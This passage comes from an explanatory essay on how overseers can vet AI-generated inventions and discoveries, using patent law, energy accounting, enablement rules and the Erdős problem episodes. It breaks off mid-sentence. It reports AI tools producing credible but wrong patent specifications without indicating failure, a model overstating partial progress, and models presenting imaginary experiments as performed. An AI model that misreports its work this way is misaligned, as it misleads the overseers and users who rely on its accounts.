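The total energy goes wrong a little later. Starting from rest, a craft of mass *m* takes a time of *mv* ÷ *F* to reach speed *v*, and in that time it draws *P* × *mv* ÷ *F* of energy. Its kinetic energy is ½*mv*², which is greater than the energy drawn once

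*v* > 2*P* ÷ *F* = 2,000 metres per second.

The mass cancels out, so a heavier craft only takes longer to get there. For a craft of 100 kg the figures are:

| Speed (m/s) | Time from rest (hours) | Energy supplied (MJ) | Kinetic energy (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 100 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 56 | 200 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 83 | 300 | 450 |

At 3,000 metres per second, the craft could in principle drive a generator and return more energy than it had used, which makes the thruster a perpetual motion machine. Speed depends on who is measuring it, as an inventor may object, but energy must balance for every observer, so a surplus found by any one of them refutes the claim.

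The same figures are normal for a rocket. An engine that expels half a gram of propellant per second at 2,000 metres per second produces 1 newton of thrust and puts 1 kW into the exhaust. The energy balances because the propellant on board was already moving with the craft, so its kinetic energy must be counted too. For a light beam, *P* ÷ *F* is the speed of light, which the craft never reaches.

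An overseer can therefore reject many such proposals in a minute from the claimed thrust and power alone, after checking that the device doesn't push on air, sunlight, a magnetic field or anything else outside it. The screen can also show how suspicious a small laboratory reading is. Klemz said his prototype moved about 2 millimetres. If it had a mass of 1 kg and hung on a one-metre line (Hacon's judgment gives neither figure), holding it there would take about 0.02 newtons. A light beam would need almost 6 megawatts to produce that force, so a draught or a stiff cable is a much more likely cause.

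### What gave earlier devices away

In 1775 the French Royal Academy of Sciences resolved to stop examining supposed perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle. *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy* (Jacob, 2005) covers the history of the second decision. The Academy turned out to be right about both, although physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s and nobody proved that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible until 1882. An overseer today has better grounds for a blanket refusal, provided it covers only claims that a conservation law or a proof rules out.

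Inventors often reveal the conflict with physical law themselves. In *T 0005/86* (1988), a European Patent Office board of appeal considered an application by an American inventor, Newman, titled "Energy generation system having higher energy output than input". His machine had a magnet turning near a large coil of wire. His representative explained that the battery would not run down if the machine reversed the current before the electrical signal reached the far end of the coil. The board tested this explanation by calculation. The rotor turned 120 times a minute, so the current would reverse about every quarter of a second. A signal moving at close to the speed of light would still be travelling through the wire after that time only if the wire were at least 10,000 km long. The smaller prototype had 31.5 kg of copper wire, which at the stated thickness comes to less than 2 km. The board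 refused the application because the description was inadequate, and did not need to decide whether the machine could work.

The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1603/13* (2019) concerned a magnetic motor that "uses its own feedback current to operate". The applicant argued that "self-sustaining" meant running only for a limited time, and that nobody could find a breach of energy conservation without a complete energy assessment, including the energy spent on making the magnets. The board answered that it needed no calculation, because the application described the machine's efficiency as "well over unity". The applicant's videos showed a rotor turning for about ten seconds, which a wheel can also do after a push.

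In a US patent application, Simon Ruskin proposed passing coal or petroleum through a strong magnetic field before burning it, and claimed that this increased the available energy 2 to 20 times. Almond (1966), in *Application of Simon L. Ruskin*, upheld the rejection because Ruskin had no measurements to support the claim. None of his seven examples compared the heat from treated and untreated fuel, although two mentioned less ash, and he did not supply the comparison when the examiner asked for it. Judge Smith dissented, finding no reason to disbelieve the claim.

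Burning a cubic metre of oil releases roughly 36,000 megajoules. Compressing it to the highest pressure in Ruskin's claim takes about 2 megajoules, and a magnetic field of the strength he specified holds about 0.4 megajoules per cubic metre. If the treated oil burns to the same carbon dioxide and water, the pressure and the field add far too little energy to double its heat, let alone multiply it by 20. But the claim required only an increase, and the court was willing to accept one of any size. A treatment that made fuel burn more completely could give a small increase without breaking any physical law, so on that version of the claim Ruskin lost only because he lacked data.

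### Claims to a function and claims to a structure

An inventor can claim a machine by its function or by its construction. *Insufficient disclosure*, from the 2023 edition of the European Patent Office (EPO) guidelines, sets out two objections to a perpetual motion machine claimed by its function. The first is that nobody could carry out the invention from its description. The second is that the machine is not "susceptible of industrial application", because industry cannot make or use something that cannot exist. Under the EPO's *Industrial application*, only the first objection applies if the claim covers only the machine's construction.

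This is because a workshop could build the claimed construction. Suppose the claim is to "a rotor carrying eight magnets inside a ring of twelve magnets". Such an object can exist, and could be sold as an ornament, but it will not run forever as described. The UK manual's *Industrial application* gives the example of a "flying gyroscope" claimed merely as an article with a particular construction. It also describes a more ordinary case, a photo-booth camera with a folded light path. The hearing officer found that folding the path could not narrow the depth of field as the patent claimed, so the invention failed on both grounds.

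Klemz's claim shows why the overseer must establish what a device is supposed to do before checking the physics. He claimed "an apparatus for generating a force" but did not say that the force would move the apparatus. Magnets and moving electrons exert forces on each other, so the claim was literally true but almost worthless. Starrs read it together with the description, which was about propelling vehicles, and concluded that the force had to act on the apparatus itself. A workshop may be able to make every part of an AI-written design exactly as specified, but the overseer should not treat that as evidence that the machine performs its intended function.

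### Impossible devices that received patents

Patent offices do not always catch claims that conflict with known physical laws. In 2005 the USPTO granted Boris Volfson a patent on a spacecraft that would be propelled by the "pressure of inflationary vacuum state" with the help of a superconducting shield. In 2018 it granted the US Navy a patent on a craft invented by Navy engineer Salvatore Pais. The craft would reduce its own inertia by using microwaves in a vibrating, electrically charged shell. A senior Navy technology official had written to the examiner in support. Navy experiments that ended in 2019 failed to confirm the effect Pais proposed.

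Both inventors relied on the vacuum around the craft. Momentum and energy must still be conserved, so an overseer doesn't need to settle what a vacuum can do. If the vacuum pushes a craft forward, it must take up the opposite momentum and supply any surplus energy, and the inventor has to show that it does. Claims of reduced inertia raise a similar problem. Suppose a craft cuts its mass from 100 kg to 1 kg, accelerates to 1,000 metres per second and then restores its mass. It spends 0.5 megajoules on accelerating but ends up with 50 megajoules of kinetic energy if it keeps its speed. If nothing outside supplies more momentum, its speed must drop to 10 metres per second when the mass returns, which is the speed the same impulse would have given it at full mass.

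US rules make it more likely that patents will be granted for devices that conflict with known physics, because the examiner must find evidence against the applicant's statements before rejecting an invention as inoperative, and USPTO guidance describes such inventions as rare. An AI system may cite one of these patents to support its own design. Models learn from patents, and a search for propulsion methods will turn up Salvatore Pais's patented "inertial mass reduction" craft alongside ordinary engines.

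### The Adams battery

Experts can also reject a machine that works. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *U.S. v. Adams* (Clark, 1966) describes a battery that Adams developed by experimenting at home. It had one electrode of magnesium and one of cuprous chloride, a copper compound. It could be stored dry indefinitely, began working within half an hour after water was added, and gave a nearly constant voltage even in extreme cold.

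Adams took his battery to the US Army and Navy within a month of applying for a patent in December 1941. Army scientists watched demonstrations, ran their own tests and still did not believe it was workable. A year later George Vinal, a government battery expert, found Adams's graphs "far from convincing" and saw no reason to go further until he had better data. In November 1943 the Army decided that the battery was feasible. The government had it manufactured without telling Adams, who found out in 1955 and sued.

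None of the doubts that Clark describes concerned a physical law. Vinal thought the claimed energy per unit of weight was unusually high, and battery makers had good practical reasons to avoid the design. The usual electrolytes corroded magnesium, and the makers considered a battery impractical if it heated up and kept reacting when disconnected. Adams's battery did both but was still useful.

Comparing Adams's claim with the energy available from the reaction would have been fairer than relying on what experts expected. The reaction between magnesium and cuprous chloride can release about 600 watt-hours per kilogram of the two materials, so a claim above that would have been impossible. A surprising claim well below that limit would have called for a measurement. An overseer who rejects an AI system's design at this stage should be able to write down which law it breaks and by how much.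 If the only objection is that specialists would not expect the design to work, that is a reason to ask for a test.

The Court even counted the disbelief in Adams's favour, as evidence that the invention had not been obvious. It gave much less weight to an older battery that the government cited, which Skrivanoff had patented in about 1880. An expert who tried to make that battery had a fire while preparing one electrode and an explosion while assembling it.

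### False claims that break no law

The USPTO's guidance lists seven examples of inventions that courts found inoperative. Newman's perpetual motion machine and Ruskin's fuel treatment would fail a check against conservation laws, but most of the others would pass.

Cold fusion is consistent with conservation of energy, since fusing hydrogen nuclei releases energy, as it does in the sun. But known physics gives the nuclei almost no chance of fusing at low temperature. In the Federal Circuit's *In Re Mitchell R. Swartz* (2000), the patent office won with published reports that cold-fusion results were irreproducible, and the court cited no law of nature. Swartz's application also described no working version. Beise (2018) reports in *Patent case* that the same court later upheld the dismissal of his challenge over further cold-fusion applications. Energy accounting is still useful for screening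 these claims because it shows what else an experimenter should find. If deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fused in the usual way and gave one watt of heat, it would also emit nearly a trillion neutrons every second.

Language models are good at finding precedents for a claimed invention, and the overseer has to check that the conditions match. Gerald Houghton's flying machine flapped, as birds do, so it plainly broke no physical law, and small flapping aircraft have flown since. His patent claim defined the machine by equations drawn from bird and insect flight. In *Application of Gerald Houghton*, Lane (1970) admitted that the judges did not fully understand the equations, but noted that no skilled person other than Houghton had vouched for them, and that equations which describe a bird need not apply to a machine. The European Patent Office made a similar point in its 2001 decision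 on low-temperature fusion. The applicant had cited Rutherford's experiments, which did turn one element into another, but Rutherford used fast particles and the applicant's were very slow.

George Eltgroth's method for controlling ageing was too vague to check against physical laws. He proposed that certain isotopes, which are heavier or lighter versions of the same element, build up in the body with age. A researcher would identify the ones that mattered and adjust them, perhaps keeping a person permanently at the level of someone aged 25 to 30. Almond (1970), in *Application of George V. Eltgroth*, upheld the rejection of his application because he had not named an isotope, specified an agent for removing one or given an example. Eltgroth argued that his method could not fail, since the researcher would keep adjusting the steps until they worked. This made the method impossible to test,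 because any failure would only mean that the researcher had not finished.

The C₃H film from the materials test also passes the screen. Heat flows from the hot side of a film to the cold side whether its conductivity is 660 watts per metre-kelvin or 6, and energy and entropy balance in both cases. Distinguishing the two films requires a more detailed calculation or a measurement.

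## Judging whether the description would let someone else make it work

An invention that breaks no physical law can still come with instructions that nobody could follow. The next check is therefore enablement, which means that a skilled person could make and use the invention from its description. A specialist can check this in a few hours of reading, without a laboratory, so it should come before any experiment.

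In *Minerals Separation v. Hyde* (1916), the US Supreme Court asked whether the experimentation needed to practise an invention was undue or unreasonable. Patent examiners still ask this, according to *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual. A description may leave the reader some trial and error, even if it is complicated, as long as people in the field routinely do that kind of work. It can omit what they already know, and it need not lead to a product good enough to sell. One method of making the invention is enough if it covers the whole range claimed. But if the method needs a chemical or an apparatus that isn't readily available, the description must explain how to get it. Availability is an easy first check on an AI-written recipe, because anyone can look up the starting materials in suppliers' catalogues.

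USPTO examiners judge the description as it stood on the filing date. The applicant can later submit an experiment showing that the invention works, but the examiner must compare its steps, materials and conditions with those in the application. A chemist who corrected the recipe along the way has shown only that the corrected recipe works. Someone vetting a claim outside the patent system can make the same comparison by asking an independent specialist to follow the text without consulting its author or the model, and to list everything they had to guess or change. A few routine choices are normal, but if the specialist had to replace a step, the description failed, even if the product works.

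### The eight Wands factors

In *In re Wands* (1988), the Federal Circuit set out eight factors for deciding whether the experimentation needed to make an invention work is undue. The case concerned methods of detecting a hepatitis B protein with antibodies, and the patent office doubted that others could obtain suitable antibodies from the description. The court disagreed because the description gave considerable guidance, workers in the field were highly skilled, and they already knew all the methods needed. An examiner must consider the evidence on every factor and cannot refuse an application based on only one.

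An invented example shows how the factors work. An AI system writes a patent application on additives that stop steel rusting in seawater. The application describes a three-step method for making a compound, K1, from chemicals on general sale, and gives yields of 81%, 74% and 68%. It describes K1 as a white solid that melts at 162–163 °C and cuts corrosion by 94%, but nobody has made K1. The application has a narrow claim to K1 and a broad claim to every compound with the same core that cuts corrosion by at least 90%. The core has three positions where a chemist can attach groups of atoms, and the application lists 20 groups for each, which makes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 compounds.

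| Wands factor | Narrow claim (K1) | Broad claim (8,000 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the claims | One compound | Every candidate that reaches 90%, however many that is |
| Nature of the invention | A small organic molecule | A family of molecules with a required performance |
| State of the prior art | Chemists have published each type of reaction | Little published work on this core |
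| Level of ordinary skill | An experienced laboratory chemist | The same |
| Predictability of the field | Fairly good for these reactions | Poor, since changing one group can destroy the effect |
| Direction given by the inventor | A full recipe | One recipe and a list of groups |
| Working examples | None | None |
| Experimentation needed | A few weeks | About 320 years for one chemist, at two weeks per compound |

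The narrow claim would probably survive at the US patent office. The lack of a working example counts against it but can never be the only reason for refusal. An examiner who thinks the recipe fails must give specific technical reasons. If something is missing, the examiner must identify it and explain why a skilled person could not supply it. It is useful to ask the same of any reviewer, because a specific objection such as "the acid in step 3 would break the bond formed in step 2" can be checked, while a claimant has no way to answer "the synthesis looks doubtful."

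A reader can catch some errors without any chemistry. The three yields multiply to 41%, so if the text elsewhere gives an overall yield of 60%, one of the figures is wrong. The melting point is harder to check. It isn't part of either claim, so a wrong value would not by itself defeat them, but chemists use melting points to confirm that they have made the right substance and that it is pure. An invented melting point is therefore worse than none. If K1 really melts at 140 °C, a chemist who followed the recipe perfectly would conclude that they had failed, and might spend weeks purifying a product that was already pure.

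The broad claim fails on almost every factor, and the Supreme Court dealt with a claim very like it in 2023.

### Claims broader than what the description teaches

The drug company Amgen had patents on antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. It described 26 by their amino acid sequences, but claimed every antibody that binds to certain spots on PCSK9 and blocks it. There was evidence that the claims covered millions of antibodies. A reader could find the others only by generating candidates and screening each one. The Supreme Court unanimously held the claims invalid in *Amgen v. Sanofi*. USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) quotes the court's rule that "the more one claims, the more one must enable", and applies it to every field of technology.

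The court did not require instructions for making every member of a class. A few examples can be enough if the description also identifies a general quality, shared across the class, that makes its members suitable for the purpose. For K1, that might be a rule about which groups work and why. An overseer could test such a rule with little lab work by having a chemist first make three or four compounds that the rule predicts will work and that look least like K1.

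Lower courts have since applied *Amgen* to other broad claims. In *Baxalta v. Genentech* (2023), the patent disclosed 11 antibodies and a way of finding more, which the Federal Circuit said was the same trial and error the inventors had gone through. *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023) concerned a botulinum toxin treatment to which at least 50% of patients would respond, which the court read as covering every rate from 50% to 100%. The claim failed because the patent had at most three examples above 50%, and a skilled person could not have got beyond 62% without undue experimentation. The K1 application has the same problem with "at least 90%", since the only result it gives is an imaginary one of 94%.

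In *In re Starrett* (2023), the applicant claimed a medium for storing data for telepathic communication. The claim contained 47 "or" clauses and potentially covered more than 140 trillion (2^47) versions. A language model can easily add alternatives like these, so a long list of variants is no evidence that anyone has thought about whether they work. Outside patents, claims are inflated in the same way when a few successful designs are presented as "a general method". The overseer should accept the designs that someone has tested and treat the method as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

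### Examples that nobody has performed

Nobody has carried out the K1 synthesis, so the application's recipe is a prophetic example. US law allows both prophetic and working examples, and only verb tense distinguishes them. "The compound was heated and melted at 162 °C" describes a measurement, while "the compound is heated and melts at 162 °C" is a prediction.

Freilich (2019), in *Prophetic Patents*, used this convention to count prophetic examples. She used a program to sort the examples in about 2.2 million US chemistry and biology patents and applications by tense. In the granted patents, 17% of the examples were prophetic, or over a million imaginary experiments. Among patents with examples, 24% had both prophetic and working ones, and 6% had only prophetic ones. These figures are well below the "nearly half" of biotechnology patents that Chin attributes to Freilich's research.

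The predictions can be very specific. Freilich classified 1,000 prophetic examples and found that 41% gave detailed results, usually numbers, and another 17% gave general ones. One granted patent describes a fictional 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumour shrinks after three years on a plant extract. Real experiments had found the extract extremely toxic.

To see whether scientists notice, Freilich took 100 patents with only prophetic examples and found a scientific publication that cited each one. In 99 cases the publication gave no sign that the experiment was imaginary. One of them cited a patent as showing that a reaction "has been carried out". This is strong evidence that scientists who cite these patents do not tell their readers the experiments are imaginary, but it doesn't show that 99% of them were deceived. Freilich counted a citation as wrong unless it made the prophetic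 status clear, and an author who cites a patent only for an idea has little reason to mention that status.

Patent examiners did no better. Freilich read the files of 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and that examiners had at some point rejected for lack of enablement or utility. Freilich found no discussion of the prophetic examples in any of the files.

Sorting by tense may also mislabel experiments that were actually performed. Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, illustrate hypothetical experiments in patents with a chemical synthesis written in the present tense, ending with 1.8 g of product "melting at 183°–184°C". They take the tense to suggest that nobody had performed it. However, the patent dates from 1976, five years before USPTO wrote the tense rule into its manual. The quantities are also consistent. The recipe adds hydrogen to 2.5 g of starting material,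 which should take up about 240 ml of gas at room temperature, and the example gives 230 ml. The product is pranoprofen, which later became an anti-inflammatory drug. The chemists may well have done the experiment and written it up in the present tense, as many recipes are. Freilich had a patent agent check the program on 100 examples, and the two disagreed on nine, but that check tested only how well the program read tenses, not whether anyone had performed the experiments.

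A court can make a whole patent unenforceable if the drafter described an imaginary experiment in the past tense to deceive the patent office. In *Apotex v. UCB* (2014), an inventor admitted that he had never performed the experiments that his patent described entirely in the past tense. In *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021), the USPTO reminded applicants to keep predicted examples distinct from ones actually performed. If an examiner suspects that a result presented as real is only a prediction, the applicant should respond with an actual test or strong reasons to expect that result.

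All of this relies on a drafter who knows which experiments took place. A language model lacks this information unless someone supplies it, and because most published accounts of experiments use the past tense, it is likely to use the past tense for imaginary ones too. The person who files the text may never notice. The verb tense in an AI-written description is therefore no evidence of whether an experiment took place. The overseer should ask who performed each example and when, and mark an example as prophetic if there is no answer.

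Freilich and Ouellette propose labelling predicted results explicitly, for example with the heading "hypothetical experiment". The 26 professional patent drafters they interviewed agreed that labelled predictions would support an equally strong patent. Several saw an advantage in leaving examples unlabelled because investors might be unable to tell them from real results, but that possible confusion is a strong reason to use labels.

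### What AI tools write when they have nothing to describe

Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025), in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, tested whether AI tools can write descriptions that would get past an examiner. They used ChatGPT-4o and two patent-drafting tools, Edge and Vaero, on four technologies in fluid dynamics. Two already existed and were probably in the tools' training data. The other two were hypothetical, and the researchers asked the tools how to implement them. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the study.

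The team considered whether a skilled researcher could reproduce the technology from the text and whether the text would satisfy a patent examiner. They were qualified to judge both, since Victoria Fang is a former patent examiner and Nicholas Ouellette is a professor of engineering. For existing technologies, the drafts generally had enough detail to reproduce the invention, but included some inaccurate or misleading statements. For hypothetical technologies, no tool produced a workable solution or an accurate technical description, and none indicated that it had failed to. The tools instead produced credible specifications that were wrong or speculative, and these were often good enough for the level of scrutiny that examiners now apply.

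The study was small and used tools from 2024. Newer systems have solved open problems in mathematics, so an overseer should not assume that AI still fails on every unsolved engineering problem. Descriptions that satisfy an examiner but are wrong are likely to remain a problem for longer. A better model will be right more often, but its errors will be harder to spot. The existing technologies in the study show why spot checks can mislead: a reviewer who verifies three correct statements about known equipment may then trust a fourth about the part nobody has built.

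Ouellette and colleagues therefore propose that inventors should have to implement some version of their invention before filing, or else meet stricter disclosure requirements for unproven technology. They would also train examiners better, bring in outside experts, use AI to flag doubtful descriptions, and give challengers longer than the current nine months to contest a patent's disclosure.

Building first may be too expensive for a lone inventor, who may need a patent application to raise money for a prototype that a large company could make in weeks. Freilich's data weaken this objection, because small companies, universities and individuals wrote only 13% of the prophetic examples, and 70% of their patents contained none. But the other 30% may include the inventors who could not afford the experiment, and we can't tell from the counts how many of them would have given up.

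Some inventions are also impractical to test early. Bone Care filed a drug patent that described an imaginary clinical trial, then ran real trials, won approval and sold millions of doses. Freilich suggests that without the prophetic example, the company might not have felt secure enough to invest in the trials. Gordon Gould's application on light amplification, the principle of the laser, counts even more strongly against the proposal. Nobody had built a light amplifier when he filed, but in *Gould v. Quigg* (1987) the Federal Circuit held that this alone was no reason to reject his application. Under a strict rule, Gould would have had to wait, and the patent could have gone to someone with a better-equipped laboratory.

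The alternative, stricter disclosure, is meant for cases like these. A drug company could make the compound, test it in cells, and explain in detail why it expects the same effect in patients. Freilich proposes another compromise, in which inventors file hypotheses labelled as such and have a grace period to replace them with real results.

Requiring applicants to build their inventions would not stop fraud, either. In 2014 the US patent office granted Hwang Woo-suk a patent on a method of cloning human embryos, more than eight years after the journal *Science* retracted his paper because the data were faked. An applicant willing to fake a result can also fake a prototype, so someone would still have to inspect it.

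These objections are mostly about the race for an early filing date. A company deciding whether to use K1 isn't in that race, so it can ask for a few grams and a measured melting point before spending anything on corrosion trials. The case for making a sample first is very strong at that stage.

### Japan's rule for materials that an AI has predicted

Freilich and Ouellette note that Europe, Canada, Japan and China are more sceptical of prophetic examples than the United States is. According to the French campaign group Inf'OGM, a European appeal board accepted in 2002 that one hypothetical example could be enough in theory, but the patent's owner could not show that the example was enough in that case and lost the patent.

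The Japan Patent Office's *Case Examples pertinent to AI-related technology* presents imaginary applications with the office's decision on each. If an applicant claims a product because an AI system predicts that it will have some property, the application must normally describe a product that someone has made and tested. This is not required if the application or other documents verify that the predictions are accurate, or if people in the field already accept such predictions in place of tests.

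In Case 51, the applicant claims an adhesive containing between 0.08% and 3.2% of compound A and between 0.001% and 1% of compound B. The adhesive must reach at least 30% of its 24-hour strength within five minutes. A neural network trained on known adhesives has predicted that mixtures in this range will do so. The application explains how to measure the strength, but nobody has mixed the adhesive or checked the network's accuracy. Specialists know that fast curing is hard to control and that the ingredients affect one another. The office refuses the application.

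Case 52 concerns fluorescent compounds that emit light at a wavelength of 540 to 560 nanometres and glow for 5 to 20 microseconds. A trained model has proposed two new structures, A and B. The applicant has made A and measured 545 nanometres and 12 microseconds, so the claim to A succeeds. The applicant argues that this result validates the model, and that the model's predictions therefore support the claims to B and to every other compound with those properties. The office rejects both of these claims because B doesn't resemble A, the application has no recipe for B, and one correct prediction doesn't establish that a model is accurate.

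That argument will become common, because applicants can present a trained model as the "general quality" that *Amgen* requires. In principle a model could meet that requirement, but only if it predicted the properties of many compounds outside its training data and the applicant published how often it was right. Another of the office's examples, Case 50, meets this standard for a method of predicting skin allergies. The applicant tested the trained model on substances left out of its training data and compared its scores with the known rates. But the office allows only the claim limited to the cell measurements and the type of allergy that the applicant had tested.

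An applicant cannot rescue an application for the glue or compound B by making the substance after filing, even if tests confirm every prediction. This is fair to rivals, because otherwise a company could file thousands of predictions, wait to see which came true and keep the early filing date. But for an overseer who only wants to know whether the glue works, a test after filing is as good as one before. The principle worth borrowing from Japan's rule is that a claim remains a prediction until someone has made the thing or measured how reliable the predictor is.

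If a company in Japan claimed the C₃H film from the materials test with its conductivity of 660 watts per metre-kelvin, the claim would fail because there is no sample and no measurement. A calculation by a method that specialists already trust might fall within the exception, but a number from a language model's table would not.

### Untested text can block real inventions

An empty description can win a patent, and it can also stop someone else from getting one. An earlier publication of the same invention counts as prior art, and US law requires much less of a publication used as prior art than of a patent application.

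Agilent Technologies had two patents on chemically modified guide RNAs, the molecules that direct the gene-editing tool CRISPR to a chosen stretch of DNA. A competitor, Synthego, challenged them using an older patent application. *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement* (Crouch, 2025) reports that the applicant had abandoned that application and that its prophetic examples had never been carried out. The patent office's appeal board nevertheless held all of Agilent's claims unpatentable, and the Federal Circuit agreed on 11 June 2025 (White & Case, *Federal Circuit reinforces standard for prior art enablement in CRISPR dispute*).

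The ruling rests on three differences between a patent and an earlier publication:

- The court presumes that the earlier publication is enabling, so the patent owner has to show that it isn't.
- The publication need only enable one version of what the patent claims, according to the law firm Finnegan, whereas *Amgen* requires a patent to enable its full range.
- It need not teach anyone how to use the invention, and nobody has to prove that the invention works.

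Asking less of a publication than of a patent makes sense because a patent restricts what the public can use for years. If a text already taught people how to make a molecule, a later applicant should not be able to take that molecule away from them. The facts also helped Synthego. Akin Gump explains in *Federal Circuit Clarifies That Enablement of Prior Art Is a Separate and Distinct Inquiry* that the older application gave specific sequences and the type and location of their modifications, and that scientists had used those modifications for decades to protect RNA from breaking down. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which the publication offered only a huge range of compounds and vague advice on doses.

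Agilent asked the Supreme Court to reconsider whether courts should presume publications to be enabling. The Court declined to hear the case, as Synthego (2026) announced on 1 April. That leaves the lower court's ruling in force, but it doesn't mean the justices agree with it.

The K1 application shows what this could mean for AI-written text. Its author could not patent the 8,000 compounds, because the description doesn't show which of them work. But if the text names each compound and gives a route to it, any one of them could count as prior art. A chemist who spends two years finding that one of them protects steel well may be unable to patent the compound itself. The chemist might still get a patent on a new way of using it, though even that is uncertain. In *Ex parte Banfi* (2015), the inventors wanted to patent the use of iodide against microbial disease. An older patent described an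 imaginary asthma patient who inhaled iodide, and the board ruled against the inventors because that treatment would also have killed microbes in her throat.

The patent owner can rebut the presumption by showing that a skilled person could not have made the thing from the text. That burden is reasonable for one document, but not if a rival can generate a thousand for less than it costs to rebut one. Crouch warns of AI systems flooding the patent system with speculative disclosures. Companies already publish on a large scale. JPAA (2025), the Japanese patent attorneys' association, lists more than 3,500 AI-related applications from the SoftBank group that were published in April 2025 alone, and later applicants have to overcome all of them as prior art, whether or not an AI wrote any of them.

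Ouellette and colleagues expect such references to cause wrongful refusals as well as wrongful grants. In 2024, the USPTO asked for public comments on how AI affects prior art and the knowledge of the skilled person (Squire Patton Boggs, *Like a Tree Falling that No One Hears*, 2024). Freilich's proposal to stop presuming that prophetic examples work would help here too. Anyone relying on an untested text would have to show that a skilled person could have made the invention from it. That should be easy if the text is as specific as the one that defeated Agilent, and very hard if a program merely listed combinations.

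Until the law changes, an overseer who finds an earlier description of an AI system's result has to ask whether anyone had made it work. The first laboratory to measure a compound that had only been described learns something nobody knew, even if a patent office treats the compound as old.

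## Checking whether the result is new

A correct and well-described result can still be old. Whether it is depends on what the claimant means by "new", which could be any of these:

- *New to the public record*: nobody had published it, in any field or language.
- *New to the model*: it was not in the data on which the developer trained the model.
- *Not obvious*: a skilled person would not have got there by a routine step from published work.
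- *Not supplied by the user*: it was not in the prompt or the attached files.

A result can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A model that has never seen an obscure theorem may prove it again, which makes the proof new to the model but not to the public record. A chemist who pastes unpublished notes into a prompt may get back a compound from those notes, which is new to the public record but not the model's invention. A patent office considers whether the result is already in the public record and whether it is obvious. Someone judging whether an AI system can make discoveries also needs to know what the model had seen and what the user told it.

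### How patent examiners test novelty

US examiners reject a claim for lack of novelty only if a single earlier document discloses every element of it, either by stating the element or by describing something that necessarily includes it. The document can be in any language and counts even if few people have read it. In *In re Hall* (1986), the Federal Circuit counted a doctoral thesis that one German university library had catalogued.

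Suppose the claim is to a glass kettle with a steel lid and a thermostat that cuts out at 80 °C. One document describes a glass kettle with a steel lid, and another describes the thermostat. The kettle is still novel because neither document describes all three elements, but it may be obvious. An examiner can combine documents to show obviousness, but must give a reason why a skilled person would have combined them and expected the result to work. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that adding an electronic sensor to an adjustable accelerator pedal was obvious, because both parts were known and car makers already wanted electronic pedals. The Adams battery also combined old parts, but it was not obvious because experts had good reasons not to put them together.

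An overseer can turn this into a search procedure for an AI system's result:

1. Write the claim as a list of elements, including any numbers and conditions.
2. Search for the content as well as the name. An earlier author may have used different vocabulary or proved something more general. Language models with web access are good at this.
3. Search where the model cannot, such as subscription journals and specialist databases. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, call their system's hypotheses "demonstrably novel" but acknowledge that it relies on open-access literature and may miss important earlier work.
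4. Compare the closest documents with the list. If one contains every element, the result is old. If it takes two or three, write down why a skilled person would have combined them, using only what was public at the time.
5. Mark every element that the prompt or its attachments supplied.
6. Ask specialists in the field, then record the searches and their date. The most anyone can conclude is that nobody had found an earlier version by then.

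Hindsight can distort the fourth step, because almost any combination looks natural to someone who has just read the answer. One partial safeguard is to give the same question, without hints, to several other models that cannot look up the result. If most of them give the same answer, the advance was probably small.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online index of the problems, called the claim a dramatic misrepresentation (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and other OpenAI researchers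 who had repeated the claim apologised. The Decoder pointed out that "found solutions" could mean either working out an answer or looking one up.

The retrieval was still valuable. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how they did it in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They gave the model a link or screenshot for each problem and told it to search for a solution despite the "open" label. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has about 700 citations, so a person would have needed a very long time to go through them. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief aside in a 1961 paper, which relied on an earlier paper in German. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, but the model sometimes overstated partial progress, so someone still has to read each paper it finds.

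Two of their examples show why keyword searches are not enough. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general result and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Part of Problem 750 was to show that a certain kind of network exists in which every group of *m* points contains nearly *m*/2 points with no links between them. A 1982 paper had built a network in which nearly all the points of any such group split into two sets, with no links inside either. The larger set must contain about half the points, which gives the result. An examiner would call the result obvious in light of the 1982 paper, even though the paper does not state it.

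According to Scientific American, AI tools have helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, mostly through literature searches. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a more carefully compiled collection of open research problems, also had to drop one item because its answer was already in the literature.

### How much an empty search proves

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333 without human help. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports. After AI systems solved Problem 397, mathematicians noticed that it was nearly the same as a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

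The largest study of such cases, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), ran an AI system on 700 "open" Erdős problems. Its count of new solutions was once nine, but fell to five in *From Solvers to Research* and to four in the February 2026 version of the study. Every reduction came from finding earlier literature, and none from a mathematical error. Checking for earlier solutions and misread questions took longer than any other step.

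Their results give a rough base rate. The system worked out eight correct answers for itself, and four of those were already in the literature. Suppose, then, that an AI system's solution to a little-studied problem has a 50% chance of being old, and that a good search finds an earlier solution 80% of the time when there is one. After one empty search, the chance that the solution is old falls to

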